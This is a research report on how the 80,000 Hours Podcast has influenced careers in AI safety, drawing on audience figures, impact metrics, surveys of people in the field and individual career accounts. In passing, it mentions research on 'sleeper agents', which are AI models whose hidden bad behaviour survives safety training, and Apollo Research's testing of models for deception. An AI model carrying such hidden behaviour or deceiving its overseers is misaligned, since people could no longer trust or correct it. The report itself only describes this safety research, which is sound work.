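# How the 80,000 Hours Podcast has influenced careers in AI safety

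## The podcast, its audience and how 80,000 Hours measures career changes

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview show about large global problems and the careers of people who work on them. 80,000 Hours, which produces it, is a London-based nonprofit that gives free career advice and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It started in 2011 and grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. Its staff try to get talented people working on the problems they consider most pressing. Since early 2025 they have concentrated on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

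In a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that its headcount grew by 53% between 2022 and 2024. By early 2026 it had 50 staff, seven of them on the podcast, according to its *Half-year update*. The review divides the work into six programmes. The website, the podcast and a newer video team mainly supply information about AGI and how to use a career to make it go well. Advising, headhunting and the job board mainly help people into roles. Advisers hold around 1,400 one-on-one calls a year to discuss people's plans and make introductions. Headhunters send hiring managers lists of candidates, and the job board advertises about 5,000 vacancies a year. 80,000 Hours describes the podcast's role as keeping people engaged and thinking about important problems.

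The first episode came out in June 2017, with Rob Wiblin as the main host, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours Podcast* entry. Luisa Rodriguez later joined him, and by August 2026 the show had four hosts, according to a recruitment notice for the organisation (De Santis, 2026). Many episodes deliberately run for two or three hours. In its annual review for 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) explained that the show was aimed at the people its advisers most wanted to meet. A typical one had studied computer science at a leading university, had read about AI safety and wanted help getting into a relevant graduate programme. The show then had 15,000 subscribers, and staff expected them to supply many more such applicants in later years. However, they did not expect listening alone to be enough. Almost none of the most valuable career changes they had recorded had happened without some in-person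 contact with the team or the wider EA community.

### The audience

The podcast's audience roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, on the figures that 80,000 Hours published in its 2025 review.

| Year | Interviews on the main feed | Estimated hours, all feeds | Subscribers, main feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 128,881 | 32,369 |
| 2021 | 29 | 195,902 | 41,190 |
| 2022 | 33 | 275,194 | 60,738 |
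| 2023 | 31 | 306,205 | 78,445 |
| 2024 | 45 | 374,880 | 99,416 |

The hours include sister feeds, but the subscriber column covers only the main show. By November 2025 the show had about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Changes to the 80k podcast*. Even if subscribers accounted for every hour in 2024, they would have averaged less than four hours each, or one or two episodes in the year. Presumably many subscribers hear nothing and some hear nearly everything, but the totals don't show how many are in the second group.

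The recent growth has also come from a different place. In late 2024 the team began to put video first. Engagement hours rose by 22% from 2023 to 2024 because of the video releases, while listening on audio platforms stayed mostly flat. YouTube supplied 20% of engagement time in 2024 and 64% in June 2025, by which point the podcast was running at an annual rate of 560,000 hours. (AI in Context, the organisation's separate and much-watched YouTube channel, does not count towards these podcast figures.)

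Staff are not sure how much the new hours are worth. 80,000 Hours conceded that the YouTube audience "may be less engaged" than its audience elsewhere. In the discussion under *Changes to the 80k podcast*, staff added that YouTube viewers find new episodes mostly through the recommendation algorithm and seldom through a subscription. According to one reply, an interview that goes over familiar arguments might persuade newcomers sent by the algorithm but add little for regular subscribers. According to another, the people the show can reach on YouTube might turn out to be "much worse" for its purposes than audiences from other channels. An hour in 2025 may therefore not be comparable to an hour in 2018, and the two should not simply go into one growth curve.

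### Listening, influence and what would have happened anyway

These figures all measure attention, and someone can listen to a hundred hours of the show without ever thinking of changing jobs. A listener may say that the show influenced a career decision, but that answer depends on memory and on how the question was worded. Counterfactual influence, meaning that the listener would have chosen differently without the show, is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe that other choice.

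In the notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours quoted one listener who had already read a good deal about AI safety, but for whom something in the interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano "really made the ideas click". The quote is good evidence that the interview influenced the listener's thinking, but it includes nothing about a job.

Habiba Islam attended the first 80,000 Hours presentation in 2011, then trained as a barrister and worked as a consultant. In 2018 William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and the organisation separately encouraged her to apply for an administrative post serving two research institutes at Oxford. She talked to staff, listened to the podcast (the episode with the philosopher Toby Ord in particular) and decided that she was happy to work on the long-run future. 80,000 Hours judged it unlikely that she would have considered such a role without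 its help. Because that help also included the 2011 talk, contact with a founder and a direct approach about the vacancy, it is hard to see how anyone could have estimated the podcast's effect separately, and the case study has no such estimate.

The same notes also describe a problem with adding up counterfactual credit. Suppose a career change is worth 50 units and two groups help bring it about, one with 49 hours of work and the other with one hour. If the change needed both groups, each is counterfactually responsible for all 50 units, and the credit adds up to 100. If either group's help would have been enough, neither is counterfactually responsible for any of it. The same problem arises when the podcast and an advising call both contribute to a career change, so the counterfactual credit for each programme need not add up to the credit for 80,000 Hours as a whole.

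### How 80,000 Hours has counted plan changes

80,000 Hours aims to produce what it calls plan changes, which are changes in people's career plans that its work helped to cause. An early definition required a shift of at least 20% in a person's confidence in a career path, cause or next step. The person also had to attribute the shift to 80,000 Hours, and there had to be a plausible story of how it came about. 80,000 Hours dropped this definition because a 20% shift is difficult to measure and the definition confused causation with attribution, according to its *New definition of a significant plan change*. By 2018, staff were counting anyone who told them that they had changed plans because of 80,000 Hours and that they expected to have more impact as a result.

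Staff then gave each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, according to how much extra impact they expected from it and how likely it was to have happened anyway. The sum was measured in impact-adjusted significant plan change (IASPC) points. A move into AI strategy research at OpenAI, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours, would typically rate 100, and starting graduate school with a view to AI safety would rate 10. A change could also get negative points if the advice had made the person's career worse.

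By the end of 2018 the cumulative total was about 6,000 points. Roughly half came from 21 people, and one person accounted for 1,000. The annual score fell from 2,211 in 2017 to 1,713 in 2018, mainly because there was no second case of that size. Because the metric depends so heavily on a few cases, it is a poor guide to whether any single programme is working.

The measure was particularly poor at showing the podcast's influence. When staff asked people with changes rated 10 what had mattered most, 21 of the 39 who answered in 2018 named the online research and 12 named advising. Of the 13 people with changes rated 100 across 2017 and 2018, five named advising, more than any other category. The podcast was not among the reported categories. It was barely a year old and may not have had time to matter, but the early data are not enough to tell.

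In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy, and the largest funder of 80,000 Hours), asked some of the people behind the top-rated changes again, in more detail, what they would have done otherwise. Some described a significantly smaller role for 80,000 Hours than the 2018 review had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* lists this as the most important error the organisation discovered that year. When re-examined, five changes formerly rated 100 or more did not meet the new standard.

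Two measures replaced IASPC:

- DIPY stands for discounted, impact-adjusted peak years. It is an estimate, built from in-depth case studies, of the valuable work that would not have happened without 80,000 Hours. The case studies also yield what the organisation calls top plan changes.
- CBPC stands for criteria-based plan change. It is quicker to apply. Someone qualifies by taking a different job or graduate course, with at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours.

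The counts on the stricter measure are small. In its review for 2020, 80,000 Hours (2021) recorded a net 11 new top plan changes and 188 criteria-based ones. Its 2022 user survey found 266 criteria-based changes among 2,138 respondents, and staff judged 19 of these to be the most impressive cases of counterfactual influence. These people most often named the website, not the podcast, as the programme that mattered most. In a later fundraising post, 80,000 Hours reported 604 tracked plan changes up to the end of 2022 and guessed that the true number was nearer 2,000, which would mean that it had not identified more than two-thirds of the people who changed plans.

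In a comment under the 80,000 Hours review of 2021 and 2022, Brenton Mayer, who ran the organisation's impact evaluation until late 2022, called DIPY the closest he had come to a single reliable metric but listed several weaknesses. It lags by years and takes hundreds of hours to compile. It depends on judgement calls, and raters often disagree with one another and with their own earlier ratings. Most of the estimates come from case studies in which 80,000 Hours staff ask the questions, so people may give the answers they think the staff would like. The organisation cannot publish those case studies. The metric also captures only a small fraction of the organisation's effects and leaves out side effects on other people. Arden Koehler, who has led the website team, called the estimates "very rough" and wrote that staff do not put much weight on them.

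The count of career changes credited to the podcast could be too high or too low. People interviewed by 80,000 Hours may overstate the podcast's influence out of politeness. But the count may well underrepresent people who only listen to the podcast, because staff found in 2019 that appeals on the podcast to fill in the impact survey worked much less well than appeals in the newsletter. The 2022 survey still relied heavily on the organisation's own channels, and 80,000 Hours promoted it three times in the newsletter and twice on the podcast.

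Timing makes these problems worse. On average, about two years pass between someone first hearing of 80,000 Hours and making an important career change, according to a member of its marketing staff in the same discussion as Mayer's comment. The fundraising post gives a gap of one to four years between a person's main year of engagement and their plan change. A viewer who found the show on YouTube in June 2025 would, on average, change careers in mid-2027. When Mayer wrote in 2023, staff had last analysed the in-depth case studies in 2020, when the podcast had about a third of its 2024 audience.

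### Placements, hours and advertising

The job board is easier to evaluate because a user either gets the advertised position or doesn't, and the employer can confirm it. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who got opportunities in 2024 that they had found on the board, including some volunteer projects and grants. It thought the true number might be up to three times as high as its tracked placements. 80,000 Hours reported that a later survey of 91 organisations found around 181 new placements. The test for headhunting is stricter still. For 2025 up to the time of the review, staff counted 15 cases in which an employer hired someone who had not applied by another route and whom it was not otherwise considering.

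The podcast has no equivalent count of placements and reports listening hours instead. This is partly because one person may use several programmes. If someone listens for three years, has one advising call and then finds a post on the job board, the placement appears in the job board's total, however much or little the podcast influenced the decision. A placement doesn't prove counterfactual influence either, since a determined applicant might have found the same vacancy elsewhere, but it does at least show that a named person took a particular job.

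Koehler defends hours as a leading indicator, because staff can measure them easily and believe that they tend to lead to career changes later. That is a reasonable working assumption, but the organisation's experience with advertising is a reason to be cautious about it. Over the two and a half years to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTube creators. The campaign succeeded by the usual measures of reach. Newsletter subscribers rose from 279,037 at the end of 2022 to 562,535 at the end of 2024, and results on average met or beat expectations. But an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 found that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as staff wanted, and staff cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. The marketing employee had already observed in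 2023 that people who arrived through marketing were, on average, less interested in the advice.

People who choose to sit through a three-hour interview have shown more interest than people who see a sponsored message. But as with sponsored messages, much of the podcast's new audience arrives because a platform showed them the podcast. It is still unknown how many of those viewers go on to change careers. In August 2026, De Santis advertised a job on the podcast team for someone to take on projects that "currently fall between the cracks", and the first example was evaluating the impact of episodes.

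## What surveys of people in the field show

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks (GCRs) or seemed likely to. GCRs are risks of worldwide disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. These two surveys are the best evidence on what draws people into AI safety, because Open Philanthropy asked people in or near the field how they got there. The EA Survey and 80,000 Hours' survey of its users cover people who follow effective altruism or use 80,000 Hours' advice, whatever they work on.

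### The 2020 survey of people working on catastrophic risks

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and EA community-building to recommend people for a survey. It wanted people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had come to the advisers' attention since mid-2017. Staff invited 242 people and offered each $200. The questionnaire took two or three hours, and 217 people completed it. About 90% responded, so non-response can't have changed the results much. The choice of whom to invite matters more, because a podcast listener who went straight into a safety job at a company where the advisers knew nobody had little chance of an invitation. Some advisers also worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

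The respondents were fairly young and highly educated. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) found that 39% had a doctorate or were studying for one, and that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. AI was one of the main fields, with some respondents in technical research or policy, but others worked in biosecurity, community-building or general research, and a large group had not settled on a field. The results are therefore not specific to AI safety.

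Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to think back over their lives since their early teens, list whatever had raised their expected positive impact above that of their peers, and pick the four most important items. Answers to this open question included family members, character traits and single conversations. Respondents later saw a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups connected with EA, rated how much each had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most. 80,000 Hours was one of the few influences that did well on both kinds of question.

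None of the published 2020 results are about the podcast. When staff sorted the open answers, they put "Finding 80K online" and "80k Coaching" under a single heading for 80,000 Hours, and the list of 34 influences had one entry for the whole organisation. One of the survey's main findings was that organisations got 60–70% of the reported impact of the listed influences, and content such as books and blog posts got 20–30%. Any credit for the podcast was counted under organisations, so the smaller share for content doesn't measure the podcast's influence.

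The survey also came early in the podcast's history. Rose, who ran it with Claire Zabel, thinks most of the influences it recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018. The podcast began in mid-2017, so even a full breakdown by programme would have covered only about the show's first year and a half, when its audience was a small fraction of its present size.

### The 2023 survey and the podcast's share

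Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people, including employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. (Capacity-building aims to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem.) Respondents again named their top four influences without seeing a list. These are some of the answers, as Open Philanthropy staff grouped them.

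| Influence named without prompting | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

Twenty per cent is high for an open question, since respondents could also name partners, parents or a lifelong interest in science. The two specialist AI safety programmes at the bottom of the table were small and new at the time, which probably explains their low counts more than any weakness does.

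Among people in the 2023 survey who said that 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% cited the podcast as an important part of that influence. People could cite several programmes, and cited the podcast more often than any other. The 45% figure was calculated separately from the 20% and comes from an 80,000 Hours update by Michelle Hutchinson, who moved from leading the advising team to leading the podcast in 2025.

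If the 45% held for the 66 people in the table, about 30 of them would be podcast cases, or 9% of all 329 respondents. This is only an illustration, because the two figures may rest on different groups. The 66 people put 80,000 Hours among the four most important influences in their lives, while Hutchinson's group is everyone who reported a significant influence. That group could easily be larger, since someone might rank 80,000 Hours sixth and still call it significant. If it had 120 people, 45% would mean 54 podcast cases, or 16% of respondents, but many of them would not have put 80,000 Hours in their top four. The podcast's share among the 66 could also be higher or lower than 45%.

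Even on the smaller estimate, the podcast would have reached a noticeable part of the field. Thirty people is close to the 37 who named Yudkowsky's writing, although the comparison overstates the podcast's influence, since those 37 named the writing itself and the 30 would have named 80,000 Hours. Nor would the estimate show that the podcast brought these people into the field, because a respondent who read the career guide, had an advising call and listened to 20 episodes could cite all three and count in full towards each programme's percentage.

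Allowing several answers may also explain why the 45% figure seems to conflict with 80,000 Hours' own data. In its 2022 user survey, the people with the most impressive career changes credited the website more often than the podcast, but that question allowed only one answer. More people will credit a programme that helped them a little, alongside others, when they can give several answers. This would fit the podcast, which many people hear for years before or after they read the advice on the website. But the two surveys also reached different people, so the difference in wording may not fully explain the conflict.

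### Memory, prompting and the funder's interest

Some respondents in 2023 were explaining decisions they had made five or more years earlier. They may recall a three-hour interview with a well-known researcher more easily than an article they skimmed, and either of those more easily than a friend's passing remark. Anyone who still listens to the podcast is also reminded of it every week. This could lead people to overrate its influence, but it could also help them remember that influence correctly.

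The 2020 survey provides some direct evidence that the form of a question changes people's answers. Open Philanthropy looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% left an influence out of their top factors on the open question, then later ranked it above one they had included. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when people chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered freely. Its staff suspected that some people who were asked whether an organisation had helped them instead answered whether they liked it. This problem does not affect the 20% figure for 80,000 Hours in 2023, because nobody saw a list first, but it may affect the 45% figure for the podcast, because people probably chose from a list of the organisation's programmes.

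Open Philanthropy, which ran the surveys, also had an interest in the answers. It granted 80,000 Hours £4.4 million (about $5.6 million) in 2023 and later recommended two more grants, worth $4.25 million together, under its programme for global catastrophic risks (GCR) capacity-building. One purpose of the surveys was to evaluate grants of this kind, and in 2023 60% of respondents put at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's team was funding in their top four. Respondents to the 2020 survey were not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, and many people in such a small field will have wanted its money at some point, so they had some reason to speak well of projects it was known to support. Leaders of several organisations on the list, including 80,000 Hours, had also commented on the design of the questionnaire.

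The results still have some value. A funder deciding where to spend its money needs to know which grants failed, and Open Philanthropy explicitly asked for criticism, including criticism based on gut feeling. It also advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking. The 45% figure is a bigger concern and has had less scrutiny. Hutchinson used it to argue for expanding the podcast team, in a post that also advertised jobs there. The post doesn't give the number of people behind the percentage or the figures for the other programmes.

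Neither survey can show what proportion of listeners go into AI safety, and more careful questions would not have fixed this. Rose pointed out that the 2020 survey mainly recorded success stories. It has very little on people who started towards this work and then gave up, or who never started, and the same is true of the 2023 survey. Thirty podcast cases among 329 respondents would be consistent with the podcast leading one listener in a hundred into the field, or one in several thousand.

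### The EA Survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey, which is open to anyone involved in effective altruism and lists the podcast separately from the 80,000 Hours website. In the *EA Survey 2020*, 20.6% of respondents named the podcast as one of up to three influences that had done most for their ability to have a positive impact, compared with 37.1% for the website and 38.7% for personal contacts. A little over 2,000 people took part. Many probably chose both the podcast and the website, so the two shares can't be added together.

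By 2024 Rethink Priorities had changed the question to cover only the previous 12 months, and respondents could choose as many influences as they liked. Among men, 15.3% chose the podcast, compared with 10% of women and 7.6% of people who were non-binary or preferred to describe their gender themselves. Men were the largest group, so the overall share was probably about 13%. 80,000 Hours reports 34% for all its programmes together. That would mean more than a third of the people who credited the organisation chose the podcast, though often alongside the website, the job board or an advising call. Hutchinson describes the podcast's result as similar to that of the EA Global conferences.

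The 2024 question covered only the past year, so the drop from 20.6% to about 13% doesn't show that the podcast lost influence. Someone who changed careers in 2021 because of an interview could have said so under the 2020 wording but not in 2024. The podcast's listening hours nearly tripled between the two surveys, but showing that its influence per hour fell would require the same question in both years.

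Selection is easier to test here than in the Open Philanthropy surveys, because Rethink Priorities knew how people had reached the questionnaire. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents had come through 80,000 Hours. Asked separately what had been important in getting them involved in EA, 59.2% of respondents named 80,000 Hours, or 53.2% when those who had reached the survey through it were excluded. If the podcast's 13% shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 12%. This small correction accounts only for how people reached the survey. Rethink Priorities also warned in 2020 that people put off by some influence might have left the community and never seen the survey. Of those who did take it, 9.6% said that 80,000 Hours had harmed their involvement in EA in some way, but there is no separate figure for the podcast.

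The 13% is good evidence that people in EA value the podcast, but it can't be turned into a number of AI safety careers, mainly because respondents decide for themselves what counts as having an impact, in any cause. Someone who took a job at a health charity after hearing an episode on vaccines should have ticked the podcast, as should someone who left a bank for an AI safety institute. GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health, got 19% on the same question in 2024. The EA Survey also misses people who went into AI safety after listening to the podcast but have no connection to effective altruism. That group may well be growing as more of the audience comes from YouTube recommendations.

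### 80,000 Hours' survey of its users

80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey asked more directly about career changes. 80,000 Hours publicly invited responses from anyone who had "ever interacted" with the organisation and asked for accounts of both good and bad influence. Nearly half of those who answered (1,021 people) said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and staff found the survey's 266 criteria-based plan changes among this group.

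Of respondents to the relevant question, 61% said that 80,000 Hours had been the most important EA-related influence on their careers. Most of the difference between this figure and the 20% in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey probably comes from who answered. 80,000 Hours promoted its survey on its newsletter, podcast and website. It also emailed everyone it had advised, people whose career changes it had already recorded, and people on an internal list of users who had said that it helped them get a job. Team leaders sent personal messages to people their programmes had helped. Because the survey sought out satisfied users, it is useful for finding cases to investigate but poorly suited to estimating how common such cases are.

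How the survey recruited respondents could also have distorted the comparison between the podcast and the other programmes. The organisation had email addresses for everyone who had spoken to an adviser, but not for people who had only listened to the show, and appeals on the podcast had worked poorly before. The survey may therefore have missed more of the podcast's successes than of the advising team's. On the other hand, listeners who do respond to an appeal are likely to be unusually enthusiastic.

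80,000 Hours' summary of the results, which it wrote for the Centre for Effective Altruism, has no separate figure for the podcast. It shows that 59% of respondents considered AI safety and AI policy to be among the world's most pressing problems, though people can hold that view without working on either. It also shows that 61% had already heard of effective altruism when they first came across 80,000 Hours, so some of them might have reached the same career by another route. In the discussion under 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022, Mayer, the former head of impact evaluation, wrote that the survey's figures had not substantially changed his view of the organisation's cost-effectiveness.

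### Surveys within AI safety

Published surveys by AI safety training programmes mostly cover what happened to participants afterwards, rather than how they came to the field. MATS pairs fellows with experienced researchers. Richards reported that 78% of the 72 MATS alumni who answered a 2024 survey were working on AI alignment or control, either in a job or independently. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what the fellowship had done for them, the most common answers among the 123 who responded were better research skills and a stronger CV. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, followed up 342 people from one of its AI safety courses and found that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full time, compared with 18 when they were accepted. None of these results mention the podcast, and a participant who first heard about alignment there would still be counted as a success for MATS or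 BlueDot.

One small survey asked people in and around alignment about the podcast by name. In the summer of 2022, the host of AXRP, a podcast for people interested in alignment research, asked people to rate books, courses, newsletters and shows they had spent at least 30 minutes on, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). The 80,000 Hours Podcast averaged 2.6, between moderately and very useful. When each average was multiplied by the number of people who gave a rating, the podcast was level with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at the top of the list. The totals imply that about 64 of the 99 people who rated anything had listened to the podcast.

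Among people trying to move into a technical alignment career, the podcast's average rating was 2.7, and its total was the highest of any resource. Among people already paid to do technical alignment research, it averaged 2.5 or less and did not make the top five, while conversations with other researchers scored 3.1. But when these researchers said what they would recommend to a newcomer, the podcast came fourth, after an introductory course, Rob Miles's videos and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. Only 30 respondents were paid researchers, so the exact order means little. They rated how useful the podcast was, but were not asked whether it was why they had gone into the field.

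## How named researchers and policy staff describe their path

The surveys measure how often people name 80,000 Hours as an influence, but not when it influenced them or what else was happening in their lives. Individual accounts are better evidence of timing and circumstances, and 80,000 Hours has published some of them.

### Two careers that 80,000 Hours presents

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to reverse-engineer what trained neural networks have learned. In 80,000 Hours' account of his career, he was finishing a maths degree at Cambridge and choosing between quantitative finance and a master's. He had read about the risks of AI for years but wasn't sure he wanted to work on them. After a one-on-one call, advisers put him in touch with safety researchers and helped him find an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.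 He did two more internships, at DeepMind and at a Berkeley research centre, and then took a job at Anthropic under the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. The podcast appears only at the end of that account, where an interview with Olah is listed as further material.

Nanda gave a longer account to Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who published it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). His list of influences starts at 14 with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. It led him to the forum LessWrong and to effective altruism. He then attended a summer programme called ESPR, made friends in the EA group at Cambridge, and later had the call with 80,000 Hours. He said the call made him realise that he had been too perfectionist about AI safety careers and could simply go and gather information.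 The introductions also gave him a much clearer idea of what the work was like. He already knew some of the people the advisers suggested, but had lacked the initiative to contact them.

The two versions differ on timing, with 80,000 Hours placing the call near the end of Nanda's degree and Nanda placing it in his second year of three. He has spoken to the advisers three times, so the two versions may describe different calls. Nanda also includes details that 80,000 Hours leaves out, such as that the pandemic put him off a master's and that he nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. He now thinks his work at the Future of Humanity Institute had almost no impact, and that the DeepMind internship did more to convince him that AI safety was a real career. Nanda's *About Me*, a third and much shorter version, goes straight from finance internships to AI safety internships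 and mentions neither the call nor the podcast.

On this evidence, the call probably made a difference, because Nanda had expected to go into finance. The podcast plays no part in the decision in any of the three versions, though Nanda has since been a guest on it.

Ethan Perez, a research scientist at Anthropic, found 80,000 Hours while he was a computer science undergraduate, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*. A web page about the world's most pressing problems got him thinking about advanced AI, and he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He then talked to an adviser about whether the long-term effects of AI should change his career. He was drawn to a proposed safety technique in which two AI systems debate and a human picks the winner, and he took an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

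Later, Perez was thinking of leaving the internship and putting off a PhD to start a robotics company with a friend. After a last-minute call with an adviser, he decided he should probably get more research experience and do the PhD. He joined Anthropic in 2022. This is unusually good evidence of counterfactual influence, because he had a specific company and co-founder in mind as the alternative, but it is again evidence about advising. The podcast appears only as a link to an episode about "sleeper agents", AI models whose hidden bad behaviour survives safety training, which Perez had helped to study.

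Neither story is a fair test of the podcast's influence. 80,000 Hours ends its page on Nanda by inviting readers to apply for a free advising call, so it has good reason to feature someone whom advising helped. Perez must have finished his first degree several years before 2022, so he may well have found the website when the podcast had few or no episodes.

### The accounts Asya Bergal collected

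Bergal's team funds capacity-building work, including 80,000 Hours, MATS and university groups, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. For her post, she asked people whose work she considered high-impact how they came to do it and which influences were most important or most counterfactual. Besides Nanda's list, she published eight accounts, each with a summary by the AI model Claude and lightly edited quotes.

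Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which he founded to test AI models for deception. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, two years before the podcast began. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and in 2022 a grant let him start safety research alongside his PhD. He joined MATS in early 2023, decided that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it, and started Apollo. He stresses the influence of people who already took AI safety seriously, grants that removed his worries about money and a stable career, and MATS, without which he says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist". People he talked to in the San Francisco Bay Area also encouraged him to try. 80,000 Hours was planning a podcast interview with him by November 2025, long after he had made these decisions.

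Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, is the only one of the nine who explicitly ranks his influences by importance. The EA group at the University of Queensland, which he helped run during a physics PhD, comes first. *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, is second. It convinced him that AI was the most pressing of those threats and that he should work on it immediately. Icecone, a 2022 workshop in Berkeley that brought him over from Australia and introduced him to funders and researchers, is third. Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which he had read at school, is fourth, ahead of the MATS reading group and research programme. Kidd got his job by sending one of the MATS organisers a document on how he would improve the programme.

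Ord's book *The Precipice* comes second on Kidd's list, which suggests that personal contact isn't the only thing that changes careers. Ord discussed the book on the podcast, and the episode may have led some people to read it, but Kidd doesn't say how he came across it.

Catherine Brewer, who makes grants in AI governance at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours before university while searching online for career advice. Brewer then read *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, and joined the EA group at Oxford, where arguments with friends led to an interest in AI safety. Someone in the group suggested a summer fellowship, and Brewer later did a second one at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, Brewer named the people in Oxford and the GovAI fellowship but didn't mention 80,000 Hours. People who first learned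 about AI safety from a podcast could leave it out of their answers in the same way.

The other five accounts are similar.

| Person | Work | Influences they stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Max Nadeau | Technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving | A small workshop in 2022; meeting people at Harvard who already worked on AI safety |
| Rachel Weinberg | Founded The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about AI | Friends who were into effective altruism; helping to run an earlier conference; deciding to start her own |
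| Adam Kaufman | Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | Harvard's AI safety group; a conversation with Redwood's chief executive at a retreat; an internship |
| Gabriel Wu | Alignment at OpenAI | Students in the Harvard group who pressed him to apply for programmes; visits to a shared research centre in Berkeley |
| Aric Floyd | Host of AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' video channel | Personal approaches from established people in EA; the Icecone workshop |

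None of the named researchers or policy staff mentions the podcast. 80,000 Hours itself comes up three times, as the source of Nanda's call, the website Brewer found, and Floyd's employer.

Nine people are too few for this to count heavily against the podcast. The 2023 survey suggested that roughly 9% to 16% of people in the field might cite it. If the true share were 9%, the chance that none of nine randomly chosen people would mention it would be about 43%. At 16%, the chance would be about 21%.

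Bergal describes her selection of these nine people as partly cherry-picked and meant to give a flavour of what her team has seen. At least five of them work for Coefficient Giving or have worked for organisations her team funds, and several met their future colleagues at the same few workshops. She would be less likely to hear of someone who listened to the podcast alone in another city and then applied to a government institute. She also chose people who had started in the last five years, many of them by 2022. She thinks people were more likely to come through effective altruism before 2023, whereas many now encounter AI safety directly.

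### Two routes outside that circle of accounts

Danny Hernandez, who worked on measuring AI progress at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, described his path in Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023). Around 2016 he was advising Open Philanthropy on forecasting. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, told him that forecasting AI progress was the most good anyone could do in forecasting. Hernandez planned to spend two days a week on it, and Karnofsky persuaded him to spend three. He then heard Karnofsky make the same case to an audience at an EA Global conference, and felt called to the work.

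The talk was a kind of broadcast, so it is closer to a podcast than most influences in Bergal's accounts. But Karnofsky had already made the case to Hernandez in person, and Hernandez says it moved him partly because he believed he could do the job. A listener who has never met the speaker may react less strongly.

Danny Hernandez was already at OpenAI when he appeared on the podcast in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The show notes included a notice that his team was hiring research engineers, so a listener could have applied directly after the interview, but the notes don't record whether anyone did.

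Joseph Bloom's move into interpretability began when he read a bleak post by Yudkowsky about humanity's chances while working at a start-up that studied proteins. In *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI Alignment over bio*, he says the post ended his assumption that smarter people elsewhere were solving the problem. He quit a few months later with a grant to retrain, then spent two or three months comparing AI safety with biosecurity, which suited his background better. He took courses, read forum posts, wrote out how a pandemic might cause extinction and questioned many people in both fields. Like Kidd's reading of *The Precipice*, Bloom's experience shows that a text can start a career change, although he still relied on conversations to decide what to do.

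### Listeners who name the podcast

Accounts that trace a particular job in AI safety to a particular episode are hard to find. On the podcast's home page, 80,000 Hours quotes a listener, Steven Bills, as saying that the show "substantially changed" his whole way of thinking about the world, but he doesn't mention an episode or a job in the quote. The same page has a short biography of Zershaaneh Qureshi, now one of the hosts, who left consulting in the water industry to work on AI risk, but it doesn't include what prompted the change.

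Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduced 80,000 Hours co-founder Ben Todd in the May 2026 episode *Your Biggest Lever*. He praised the 80,000 Hours podcast and blog as a source of new ideas, but the service he described as useful to him personally was the advising.

The most detailed case is still Habiba Islam's from 2018, in which the interview with Toby Ord was one of several influences. She and the listener who credited the Paul Christiano interview were both already interested, and the podcast helped settle their thinking.

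The 80,000 Hours episode *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* is an obvious place to look for more cases. Olah explains what researchers have learned about how AI models work internally and what Anthropic plans to study next. The episode would be a natural introduction to interpretability for a programmer who had never heard of the field. But to show that it led to a job, we would need a listener's account of hearing it, what they did next, and ideally what they had planned to do before.

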